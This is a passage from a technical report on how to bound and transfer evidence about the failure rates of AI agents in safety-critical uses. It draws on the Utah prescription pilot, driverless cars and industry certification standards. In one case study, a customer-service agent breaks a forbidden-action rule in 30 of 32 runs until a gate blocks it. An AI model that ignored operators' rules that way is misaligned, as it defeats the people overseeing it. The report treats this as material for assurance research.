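On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without such a check could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

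The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It adds that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the system asks the questions a physician would ask, and that patients must still see a clinician regularly.

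The reply is convincing about phase one, where the physician can refuse the renewal. It is much weaker about the later phases, which remove or delay the safeguard it relies on most. The pilot is supposed to find out whether the system's questions can replace a physician's reassessment, so the state can't assume that they can.

Some later changes were closer to what the board wanted. The office set up a working group with the board and, in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), considered whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. The state's slides list better requirements for health records among the planned improvements. The state also removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list of about 190 drugs.

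About three months after launch, the state said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

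An absence of harm reports is weaker evidence than the Kenyan follow-up calls. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company that renewed the prescription. There is also no comparison group, so even a complete count of harms wouldn't show whether ordinary renewals cause fewer.

### Where the Utah pilot stands

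Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The agreement's first term ends that month, and an extension is not automatic. So far, Utah has tested a system that prepares renewals for physicians. The state has not yet let Doctronic use its permission for the AI to renew prescriptions on its own, though the system is often described as doing so.

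The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

The programme has meanwhile grown. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes agreements with two large health systems, three more company pilots and oversight by third-party evaluators. One new company, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild or moderate acne and recommend a first prescription for it. The outside evaluators address a weakness in the Doctronic data, but the state moved from renewals to new treatments before its first pilot had produced any evidence about AI working without prior approval.

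### Machines that steer, control and fly

Some physical systems have worked without a person approving each action. They are not language-model agents, but they show how much evaluators can learn from a field record.

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025, the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's own staff made the comparison, but the company must report crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check part of it.

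This is strong evidence about injuries, and the distance is large enough to analyse different kinds of crash separately. It is weak evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet has driven much further since, and its record will become more informative if its software and the roads it uses don't change too much.

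Like the isolation agent, the car has real authority, but its task is very different. It chooses among steering, braking and accelerating many times a second, and it can often correct a slightly wrong choice a moment later. The isolation agent reads documents and writes a plan, and if the plan omits a valve, there may be no sign of trouble until somebody opens the joint.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has run an AI controller in a real chemical plant. For 35 days in early 2022, the controller adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The company reported stable operation throughout, and the plant's owner adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Of the trials covered here, this one has the setting closest to the invented plant, but its method is different. The controller learned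 by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a score. It worked with a fixed set of measurements and valves, and did not read drawings or write permits.

Thirty-five days is also short by the standards of process safety. Even if the controller had no dangerous failures in that time, the result would still be consistent with a rate of one every 12 days. Demonstrating the lowest safety integrity level by testing alone would take 34 years without a dangerous failure. The 2022 trial showed that an AI could control the column under ordinary conditions, but the plant still needed its conventional protections for other conditions.

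In the United States, the Air Force and the military research agency DARPA let AI fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a fighter with a human pilot in 2023. Safety pilots sat in the AI-flown aircraft and could take over. The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between them. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software without a failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 13%. Changing the software so quickly is a success for a research programme, but it makes reliability harder to establish because hardly any two flights tested the same system.

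Nuclear power has produced less evidence of this kind, because operators have mostly kept generative AI to paperwork. In 2024, for example, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced that it would install a tool to search its technical documents. Giving the tool no control over the reactor is a sensible limit, but mistakes in paperwork can still kill people, as in the example of the invented isolation agent. An engineer who follows an outdated procedure found by a search tool can cause damage far from the computer. Assessing that hazard would require a record of how often the tool returned the wrong version of a document, as well as how quick and useful its searches were.

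### Hazards too rare for any of these trials

The trials counted very different things, so their success rates can't be compared. It is more useful to know how high each trial's true failure rate could be even if it had recorded no failures. The last column below gives this upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming that the cases were independent and the people checking them missed nothing.

| Trial | Who could stop a mistake | What it measured | What a spotless record would still allow |
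|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, randomised trial | The clinical officer | Treatment failure within 14 days | Serious harm from the tool in about 1 visit in 1,000, after allowing for shared officers |
| Utah, original phase-one gate | The reviewing physician | Agreement between AI and physician | A wrong renewal in 1 case in 84 |
| Waymo, 56.7 million miles | Nobody in the car | Crashes, by type and severity | Almost five times the human death rate |
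| Yokogawa, 35 days | Plant operators | Stable control of one column | A dangerous failure every 12 days |
| X-62A, 21 flights | Safety pilots | Flight and combat manoeuvres | A failure on about 1 flight in 8 |

The Kenyan limit applies to harm to patients after an officer had considered the advice, so it is not comparable to the invented plant's target of 1 wrong plan in 1,000, even though the numbers look close. The plant's target applies to the agent's own errors before anybody reviews them. By that measure, AI Consult's red-alert advice was at least somewhat unsafe about 42 times in 1,000.

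If the Utah system missed a dangerous drug interaction once in 10,000 renewals, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the error in 250 cases and a 12% chance in the 1,250 cases originally planned for the first two phases. If the system later handled 100,000 renewals a year, with only a sample of them reviewed, it would miss about ten such interactions a year. Testers would have to look for this hazard deliberately, using invented patients whose records contain the interaction.

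None of the LLM trials has measured what happens without a human reviewer. The Kenyan officers made every decision, and Utah's physicians have approved every renewal so far. Waymo has a record of operating without a human driver, but driving requires few of the skills needed to read a patient's history or a plant's drawings.

Larger patient numbers also wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of a fault that affects everyone at once. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some officers who were supposed to work without it, and the team corrected it after 45 cases. A similar error that switched off the red alerts could have affected every clinic at the same time. To estimate this risk, evaluators need to count changes to the software, the instructions or the model. A plant might collect 5,000 error-free plans but make only 20 such changes. If all 20 went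 well, the chance that the next one causes a failure could still be as high as 14%.

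## When does evidence from one application support use in another?

Suppose a company has spent more than two years testing its isolation agent at plant A and now wants to use it at plant B. Repeating the trial would take about as long again, but if the company assumes that the results still hold, somebody could die. How much evidence it can carry over depends on which differences between the plants change how often the agent fails, and on whether anyone has measured those differences.

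### What can differ

The easiest correction is reweighting, which takes plant A's failure rate for each type of job and averages these rates over plant B's mix of jobs. It requires only a count of B's jobs by type, but it can't correct for every difference between the plants.

| Difference | Example at plant B | Can reweighting correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More jobs with several lines or poor documents | Yes, if plant A tested every kind of case |
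| Failure rate within a kind of case | A job that looks routine involves a pipe missing from the drawing | No. Testers have to find the cause and treat it as a separate kind, or run new tests |
| Severity of a failure | Toxic gas in lines where plant A has water | Yes, with B's own estimates of harm, if testers know the failure rate on the dangerous lines |
| Tools and interfaces | Scanned drawings instead of files that list every valve | No. This needs new tests |
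| People | Vaguer work orders, or engineers who check less carefully | Partly. Vaguer orders change the mix, but B has to measure its own engineers' catch rate |

Severity can change the risk without changing the failure rate, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent fails equally often on toxic and harmless lines, and toxic lines make up 2% of A's jobs and 20% of B's. A wrong plan at B is then ten times as likely to involve toxic gas. The company can calculate this without new tests if it already knows that the agent does no worse on toxic lines.

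Whether differences between the plants' reviewers matter depends on the claim. Plant A's claim is about how many plans are wrong before review, so a careless reviewer at B can't make it false. But if B's engineers catch fewer wrong plans than A's do, more of the agent's errors get past them.

Differences in tools can matter just as much. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark from 42% to 78%, and no one could have predicted this increase from the number of cases.

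### The same agent with a different mix of jobs

The formula for reweighting is:

failure rate = Σ (share of each kind of case × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose the company sorts jobs into three kinds. Routine jobs have few lines and complete documents. Unusual jobs involve equipment that planners seldom see. In degraded jobs, a document is missing or illegible, or one of the agent's tools isn't working.

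| Kind of job | Agent's failure rate | Share of A's jobs | Wrong plans at A | Share of B's jobs | Wrong plans at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Unusual | 1% | 4.5% | 0.045% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Degraded | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% | 1.00% |
| All jobs | | 100% | 0.19% | 100% | 1.27% |

The agent fails almost seven times as often at plant B as at plant A, although its failure rate is no higher at B for any kind of job. Nearly four-fifths of the wrong plans at B come from degraded jobs, which hardly ever occur at A.

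For the same reason, tests at plant A can't give a precise estimate of B's failure rate. A test of 3,000 plans in A's usual mix contains about 15 degraded jobs. If the agent got two of them wrong, the 90% confidence interval for its failure rate on degraded jobs would run from about 2.4% to 36%. B's overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.9%, even if the other two rates were exactly right. Testing thousands more routine plans at A would hardly narrow that range.

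Reweighting also can't estimate the agent's failure rate on a kind of job that B has but A never tested. Suppose 2% of B's jobs are on a unit whose only drawings are hand sketches. The agent might get all of those plans right or all of them wrong, so B's overall failure rate could be anywhere between about 1.2% and 3.2%. A small test can narrow this range. If the agent gets all 30 plans right in a test using hand sketches, its failure rate on such plans is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, and these jobs add at most 0.19 percentage points to the overall failure rate instead of two.

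### When the failure rates carry over

The table was based on the assumption that a routine job is as easy for the agent at B as at A. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when an assumption like this is justified. The problem, which they call transportability, is how to use the result of an experiment in one population to draw conclusions about another that researchers can observe but can't experiment on.

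Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers in the example are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can estimate the average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. This is the same calculation as for the two plants.

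The method can fail if the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn the language younger. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data could look identical in both situations, so researchers need to know what caused the difference in skill before they can choose a formula.

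A drawing's revision date could mislead the company in the same way. At plant A, a recent date means somebody has compared the drawing with the pipes. Suppose plant B's drawing office instead put new dates on the old drawings when it scanned them. A job with a recently dated drawing would count as routine at both plants. But if 1 in 50 of B's routine jobs has a pipe missing from the drawing, and the agent gets all of those wrong, its failure rate on routine jobs is 2.1% at B, compared with 0.1% at A. B's overall rate is then about 2.7%, more than twice what reweighting predicted.

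To look for problems like this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then mark every point where the two populations might work differently. Researchers can carry the average result over by reweighting if they have measured a set of background factors and, with those factors held fixed, none of the differences marked on the diagram affects the outcome.

For the isolation agent, the diagram would have arrows from the kind of job, the accuracy of the drawing and the document system to a wrong plan. The company marks the first two because the mix of jobs and the accuracy of drawings differ between the plants. If it has measured the agent's failure rate at A for each combination of job and drawing accuracy, it can reweight those rates by how often each combination occurs at B. If B also has a different document system, that difference affects the plans directly,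 and A has no results with B's system to reweight, so the company has to test the agent with that system. If the company has to mark everything in the diagram, it can't use A's results for B.

Leaving an item unmarked means assuming that the two plants work alike in that respect, and somebody should be able to defend that assumption. The company's statisticians can't do this alone, because it requires knowing how each plant keeps its drawings.

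In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment changes the weights. A drug may act partly through a marker such as cholesterol, so researchers have to weight by marker levels under treatment. An agent can also change the mix of jobs it receives. Suppose planners at B write less careful work orders once they have the agent, and degraded jobs rise from 10% to 15% while routine jobs fall to 65%. The failure rate would then rise from 1.27% to about 1.8%. A count of jobs from the year before the agent was introduced would not show this change.

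Pearl and Bareinboim describe what theory permits in ideal situations. They leave out the error from small samples, which is a large part of the problem at B.

### What a clean test supports under a different mix

An agent good enough for sampled review might get through 3,000 plans at A without a failure. The company then has only an upper limit, with no failure rates to reweight. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) show how to adjust that limit for a new mix. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, such as the one at Sizewell B in England, which engineers tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure per 1,000 demands.

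Let nᵢ be the number of clean tests on one kind of case and qᵢ the unknown failure rate for that kind. The chance of seeing no failures in the whole test is close to, and never more than, exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At 95% confidence, the failure rates that a clean test doesn't rule out satisfy:

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.0

The cautious assumption is that all the undetected failures are of the kind that matters most at the new plant. If pᵢ is that kind's share of the new plant's jobs, the limit is:

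failure rate ≤ 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

The next table applies this to 3,000 clean plans in A's usual mix.

| Kind of job | Clean plans at A | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Share of B's jobs | Wrong plans this could cause at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2,850 | 0.11% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Unusual | 135 | 2.2% | 20% | 0.44% |
| Degraded | 15 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |

The test supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1% at plant A, but only 2.0% at plant B. The limit is 20 times as high at B because degraded jobs are 20 times as common there. Bishop and Povyakalo also express this as a loss of relevant tests. Only 150 of the 3,000 plans count towards the claim at B: 105 routine, 30 unusual and 15 degraded.

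Evidence carries over much better from B to A. If the agent got 3,000 plans right in B's mix of jobs, the limit at A would be about 0.14%, because A has only 1.36 times B's share of routine jobs and a smaller share of every other kind. A company with several plants might therefore run its silent trial at the plant with the largest share of difficult jobs.

The company could also plan A's test with B in mind. Bishop and Povyakalo recommend "padding" the test with extra cases of rare kinds. In their example, one kind made up only 6 of 3,000 tests. When its share of real demands rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the true upper limit rose from 0.1% to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that kind brought the limit back down to about 0.22%. For the two plants, adding 465 unusual and 285 degraded jobs to the original 3,000 would keep the limit at 0.1% for both mixes.

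The limit depends heavily on how the company sorts its jobs. If it combined unusual and degraded jobs, it would have 150 clean plans for a category that makes up 30% of B's jobs, and the limit would appear to be 0.6% instead of 2.0%. That figure is too optimistic, because degraded jobs make up a tenth of the combined category at A but a third at B.

The method also assumes that each kind of case has the same failure rate at both plants. It can't detect a misleading revision date, so the company needs Pearl and Bareinboim's analysis before it uses Bishop and Povyakalo's formula.

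### Reused software outside its tested range

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the independent inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements and the direction it points. One part aligned the system before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 needed this so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its developers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have the same software.

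During the flight, that part of the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below this limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded it. The computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

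In Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the number of tests on this kind of case would be zero. No number of failure-free Ariane 4 flights could have shown how the software would behave at speeds Ariane 4 never reached so early in flight.

The developers had several chances to notice the fault. They had identified seven variables at risk of this error but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or large safety margins would keep the other three small. The project partners also agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the system's requirements, so nobody tested the software against it. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. In the full-system simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The board saw a definite risk in assuming that "previous use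 on Ariane 4" had validated such critical equipment.

Lions recommends stating every restriction on the use of such equipment explicitly. For the isolation agent, the company could list the drawing formats, types of equipment and largest number of lines that the tests covered. The harness could then refuse any job outside those limits. Such a check would have helped with a known quantity like velocity, but it wouldn't catch a missing pipe, because the harness can't check a difference nobody has recorded.

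### The same model in different hospitals

The same software can perform very differently from one site to another, even without an obvious change like a faster rocket. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the electronic health records supplier Epic, predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It is a prediction model rather than an agent. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

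Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the findings.

Different rates of sepsis can't by themselves explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is. Part of the explanation was a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which his team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

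Reweighting can't correct for a difference in how failures are defined. If plant A counted a plan as wrong only when the crew found a live line, and plant B counted every omitted valve, A's failure rate would not be an estimate of B's. The company would have to regrade A's saved plans by B's definition.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common sepsis is, and reweighting can correct for that. Suppose a tool flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. If 7% of patients have sepsis, about 31% of alarms are real, but if only 2% have it, the share falls to 11%.

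Some later studies supported the Michigan result, but findings varied widely. External tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on a single outside study could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

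Epic has since released a second version, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates on 227,091 inpatient stays in four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but the differences between institutions are still large. If we compare a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, a model with an AUC of 0.92 gives the wrong patient the higher score 8% of the time, and one with an AUC of 0.82 does so 18% of the time. The researchers also found many false alarms and advised each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

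### A second robot in a day

Developers can often move an agent based on a language model to a new application by rewriting its instructions instead of training a new model, but evidence from the original application is harder to transfer than the agent itself.

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), Lima, Vinci and colleagues built an agent around OpenAI's o3 model. The agent plans a task, calls one robot skill at a time and checks the result. They first used it on Mobipick, an indoor robot with an arm that fetches tools and boxes from tables, then adapted it in about one day to Valdemar, an outdoor robot that scans plants. Most of the work was rewriting the agent's description of the robot, its surroundings and its permitted actions, and connecting the same tools to the new robot's software. According to the abstract, they deployed the system on two physical robots, but the Valdemar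 experiments they report took place in simulation.

The experiments were designed as proofs of concept and have no reported failure rates, so there are no rates to reweight. The two robots also faced different hazards. On Mobipick, the agent chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although its instructions described the screwdriver as harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. Valdemar has no such task. Its hazards include running out of battery far from its shelter and driving while still inside the shelter, and no number of safe grasps by Mobipick would be evidence about either.

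A weakness did carry over, because its cause was in the part of the harness that both robots shared. The agent learns about unexpected events only when it checks for them, and it can check only between actions. On Mobipick, it checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, despite repeated changes to its instructions. On Valdemar, the same design meant that if the battery ran low just after the robot set off, the robot would keep driving away from the charger until it reached its destination.

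Bad results are often easier to transfer than good ones. If a failure at plant A has a cause that also exists at plant B, that is reason enough to look for the failure at B, even if nobody knows how often it will happen there. To claim that a low failure rate at A will hold at B, the company has to rule out every difference between the plants that could raise it.

### Should any evidence cross?

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes a strict rule of "no evidence transfer across deployments". A deployment is a particular combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. Changing the model, prompt or tool set creates a new deployment, so the rule also covers a supplier's routine updates.

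Huang analysed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. One of the agent's 20 rules forbids restoring a phone line once the records show that the contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. Huang then replayed the recordings through a gate, which is software that refuses the forbidden action, and it blocked all 30 violations. As long as every such action has to pass through the gate, the agent can't break this rule.

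However, adding the gate creates a new deployment. In the original runs, the agent always followed seven of the other rules. Under the strict rule, none of those results count for the agent with the gate, because nobody has seen what it does after a refusal.

This is too strict for most of the runs. In 426 of the 456, the agent never attempted the forbidden action, so the gate would have had no effect. If nobody tells the agent about the gate, those runs are equally good evidence for the new system. The only uncertainty is about what would happen in the other 30 runs, or about 7%, after the gate refused the action. Pearl and Bareinboim's reasoning leads to the same conclusion, since the one difference between the systems can affect the outcome only through a refused action. The company could likewise test the isolation agent with a new limiter by focusing on what the agent does after the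 limiter rejects a plan.

Taken literally, the strict rule would also prevent plant A from using its own results, because the mix of tasks is part of the deployment and changes whenever a maintenance shutdown begins. Using last year's tests to decide what to do next year is already a transfer of evidence.

Huang's wording is softer in places. For example, he writes that results from the gated system can't support claims about the ungated one "without a transfer argument". Read this way, the rule is a sensible default that evidence from one application doesn't support use in another unless somebody explains in writing why it should. Huang doesn't develop such an argument, but Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram is a good way to construct one.

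The best reason for a strict default is that Ariane's engineers also had arguments for reuse and thought them sound. But a complete ban could make matters worse. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers tend to make in private the assumptions that would let a result carry over, because stating them invites criticism, while listing threats to the result looks prudent. A manager at plant B who lacks the resources for 3,000 new plans may likewise rely on plant A's record without telling anyone.

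To compare the two approaches on the invented plants, suppose the company wants to claim fewer than 1 wrong plan in 1,000 at B, and the agent has already got 3,000 plans right at A.

| | Strict rule | Partial transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for A's results | None | 2,100 routine, 135 unusual and 15 degraded plans |
| Clean plans still needed | 3,000 in B's mix | 465 unusual and 285 degraded |
| Judges' time, at an hour per plan | 3,000 hours | 750 hours |
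| Main way to go wrong | Managers find it too expensive and ignore it | Jobs of the same kind are harder at B |

Partial transfer saves three-quarters of the judges' work but may save hardly any calendar time. If B also plans 2,000 jobs a year, only 200 of them will be degraded, so collecting 285 takes about 17 months, against 18 months for the full 3,000. To finish sooner, the company would have to use archived jobs or create degraded ones in a sandbox. Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers can sometimes combine results from several sources when no single one is enough, so a third plant with many degraded jobs could also help.

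Plant B currently gets little more credit under partial transfer than under the strict rule. Plant A's claim covers only drawings that staff have verified within the past year, and B has none, so the agent's record at A doesn't apply to B's routine jobs, however similar they look. B can change this by sending people to check the drawings against the pipes. Each verified drawing brings more of B's jobs within the context tested at A, provided the agent and its document system are the same. Under the strict rule, B would get no credit for that work.

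The company should also check a sample of routine jobs at B before relying on the transfer. If the agent's failure rate on them were 5%, a test of 60 plans would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate were 1%, the same chance would require about 300 plans. Tests this small can show that the transfer has failed, but they can't confirm a rate of 0.1%, so that part of the claim still depends on the argument that the plants are alike.

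That argument could be wrong, so the company should first use the transferred evidence to start B at a level of authority where engineers approve every plan. If the agent did much worse at B than at A, the engineers could still stop most of its wrong plans, whereas sampled review would let nearly all of them through.

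## How do established safety industries reuse evidence, and do their methods fit agents?

Carmakers, railways, aircraft makers and process plants all use parts already tested for another product or site. Repeating every test each time would cost too much, so each industry has rules on when earlier evidence counts. The rules were written for conventional equipment and software, but the company moving its isolation agent from plant A to plant B has much the same problem in deciding which evidence from plant A still counts.

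### Cars: a part developed for an assumed use

A chip supplier often doesn't know which cars its chip will go into. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, therefore lets suppliers develop a "safety element out of context", meaning one designed without knowing the final system. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software.

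The supplier guesses what safety requirements its customers will have, develops and tests the part against them, and writes a safety case showing that the part meets them. It also lists the conditions that each customer has to fulfil, called assumptions of use. The customer receives a safety manual containing the guessed requirements and the assumptions of use.

The customer can then rely on the supplier's tests and analysis up to a stated safety level, but only after checking that the assumed requirements match what the car needs and that the assumptions of use hold. The manual may also require further tests, which ZVEI warns customers can easily miss. If the requirements or assumptions don't match, the customer has to add other safety measures or find a different part. The chipmaker Microchip requires customers to meet every assumption listed in its manual.

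A part made for many customers usually has functions that a particular car doesn't need. The customer must make sure these stay off, for example by checking that the car's other software calls only the functions it should. Deleting them would create a one-off version that could no longer benefit from the part's use in other projects. The Ariane 5 disaster shows the danger of leaving such functions on, since the software that failed was doing a job only Ariane 4 needed.

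### Railways: conditions passed from one safety case to the next

EN 50129, the European safety standard for railway signalling, divides safety cases into three kinds. A generic product safety case covers a product, such as a device that counts the wheels passing a point on the track, regardless of where it is installed. A generic application safety case covers a standard design for a class of uses, such as level crossings. A specific application safety case covers the track layout, settings and installation at one place, such as a particular level crossing.

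Each safety case comes with conditions. The maker of the wheel counter might set a maximum train speed, for example. The designers of the level crossing then have to show that their design meets this condition or pass it on to whoever builds a particular crossing. The builders can reuse both generic safety cases if they show that they have met every condition passed on to them, but not if somebody has changed the product without reassessing it.

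For the isolation agent, the generic product could be the limiter, the simple program that checks the agent's plans against the drawing. The limiter can be relied on only if the drawing shows every pipe. The generic application could be using the agent with that limiter to plan pump isolations at any plant. Its designers can't check the pipes at plants they have never seen, so they would pass this condition on to each plant. Plant B, the specific application, would have to send people to compare its drawings with the pipes.

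### Aviation: credit for each objective

*Reusable Software Components* (2004) is optional guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose records still list it as active. It covers software such as operating systems and communication protocols. Before this guidance, developers had no procedure for transferring accepted evidence directly from one company's project to another's.

For each objective in the aviation software standard DO-178B, the developer of a component has to state what evidence it has, what it assumes, and whether it wants full, partial or no credit. Full credit means the new user has nothing left to do. If any work remains, the credit is partial, even if the developer has explained exactly how to finish it. A new user who breaks an assumption, for example by using a different compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code), loses the credit for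 that objective.

The FAA accepts a component only as part of an actual certification project, and then writes the developer an acceptance letter. Later users can rely on the letter without another FAA review of the component's data, as long as the component is unchanged, they stay within its limits, and nobody has raised a safety concern. They still have to confirm the assumptions, test the component with the rest of their system, and look into any problems from earlier use.

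The letter does not cover a modified component. The FAA may also end a component's reusable status after a mandatory safety order on any system that contains it. Developers therefore have to keep a list of the component's users and share reports of problems with them. The isolation agent's supplier could do the same, so that staff at plant B learn of a dangerous plan at plant A before the agent gives them a similar one.

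### Process plants: proven in use

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, also lets engineers rely on a part's service record. To count as "proven in use", the part needs a narrow, clearly specified function and a documented record for one specific configuration. The new user has to show that the earlier operating conditions were the same as the new ones or close enough, analyse any differences, and show that the record is long enough for the required integrity level. Earlier operation counts only if people reliably detected and reported failures, and the record doesn't automatically carry over to a modified part.

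Many copies of a system can build up a record quickly. One hundred identical units would take about four months to accumulate the 34 failure-free years needed for the lowest integrity level for a system in constant use. If 20 plants each planned 2,000 isolations a year with the same version of the agent, they would produce 3,000 plans in about four weeks. But every plant would need judges to check the plans, because a wrong plan that hurts nobody may never appear in an ordinary log.

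The supplier of a language model can't make this argument just because millions of people use the model every day. Most of them don't use it to plan isolations, many wrong answers go unreported, and the model on sale now may not be the one they used last year.

### Guarantees and assumptions

All four methods depend on a developer's guarantee of how a component will behave if certain assumptions hold. The developer provides evidence for the guarantee, and each new user provides evidence that the assumptions hold. When the evidence is a service record, the main assumption is that the new use resembles the old one.

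Promises like this can form a chain. *Transferable Safety* (Fenn, 2013), a presentation on defence software for BAE Systems, describes safety-case contracts in which one component guarantees what another depends on. At the invented plant, the survey team guarantees that the drawing shows every pipe. The limiter assumes this and guarantees that any plan it passes closes every path on the drawing from an energy source to the mechanic. The crew still has to close the right valves, so the chain also depends on correct valve labels.

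Fenn worries most about context that nobody wrote down because it seemed too obvious. Suppose that "closed" in the permit register means closed and locked at plant A, but only closed at plant B. The agent could read both registers correctly and still treat an unlocked valve at B as safe. Longer lists of assumptions don't fully solve this, and Fenn asks whether too much context might be as bad as too little.

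Evidence may not carry over even when the requirements are identical. Fenn asks what evidence would still be usable if a second aircraft needed software to do the same job, but with a different compiler, a faster processor or a different way of scheduling tasks. Equivalent changes for the isolation agent might be a supplier switching to a compressed version of the model, or a harness that cuts long documents short.

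Two users' rules can also differ in what they give credit for. According to Fenn, the UK did not directly accept the American certification of military aircraft. She also contrasts two standards: a military one that gave credit for reducing the chance that a hazard would lead to an accident, and a civil one that was stricter about such credit. Suppose both plants want fewer than 1 job in 10,000 to go ahead with a live joint. Plant A counts the crew's test, which catches nine in ten wrong plans, so its agent can get 1 plan in 1,000 wrong. If Plant B's rules give no credit for that test, the agent itself has to meet the target of 1 in 10,000, and showing that it does takes about ten times as many error-free plans.

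### What plant B can reuse

The table below applies guarantees and assumptions to the invented agent, assuming that both plants use exactly the same model, harness and limiter.

| Status at plant B | Evidence from plant A | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Analysis of the limiter's code | The code and settings are the same |
| Transfers | Tests showing that the harness stops when a work order has no equipment number | This check doesn't depend on the plant |
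| Transfers | List of the agent's known failures and their causes | B can look for the same causes |
| Transfers on a condition | Failure rate on routine jobs | B's staff verify the drawings, convert them to A's file format and test a sample of jobs |
| Transfers on a condition | Stress tests with stale drawings | The errors in B's drawings resemble the ones that A's testers planted |
| Transfers on a condition | The judges' own error rate | B uses the same judges and the same definition of a wrong plan |
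| Must be repeated | Tests of the connection to the permit register | B has a different register, which can fail in different ways |
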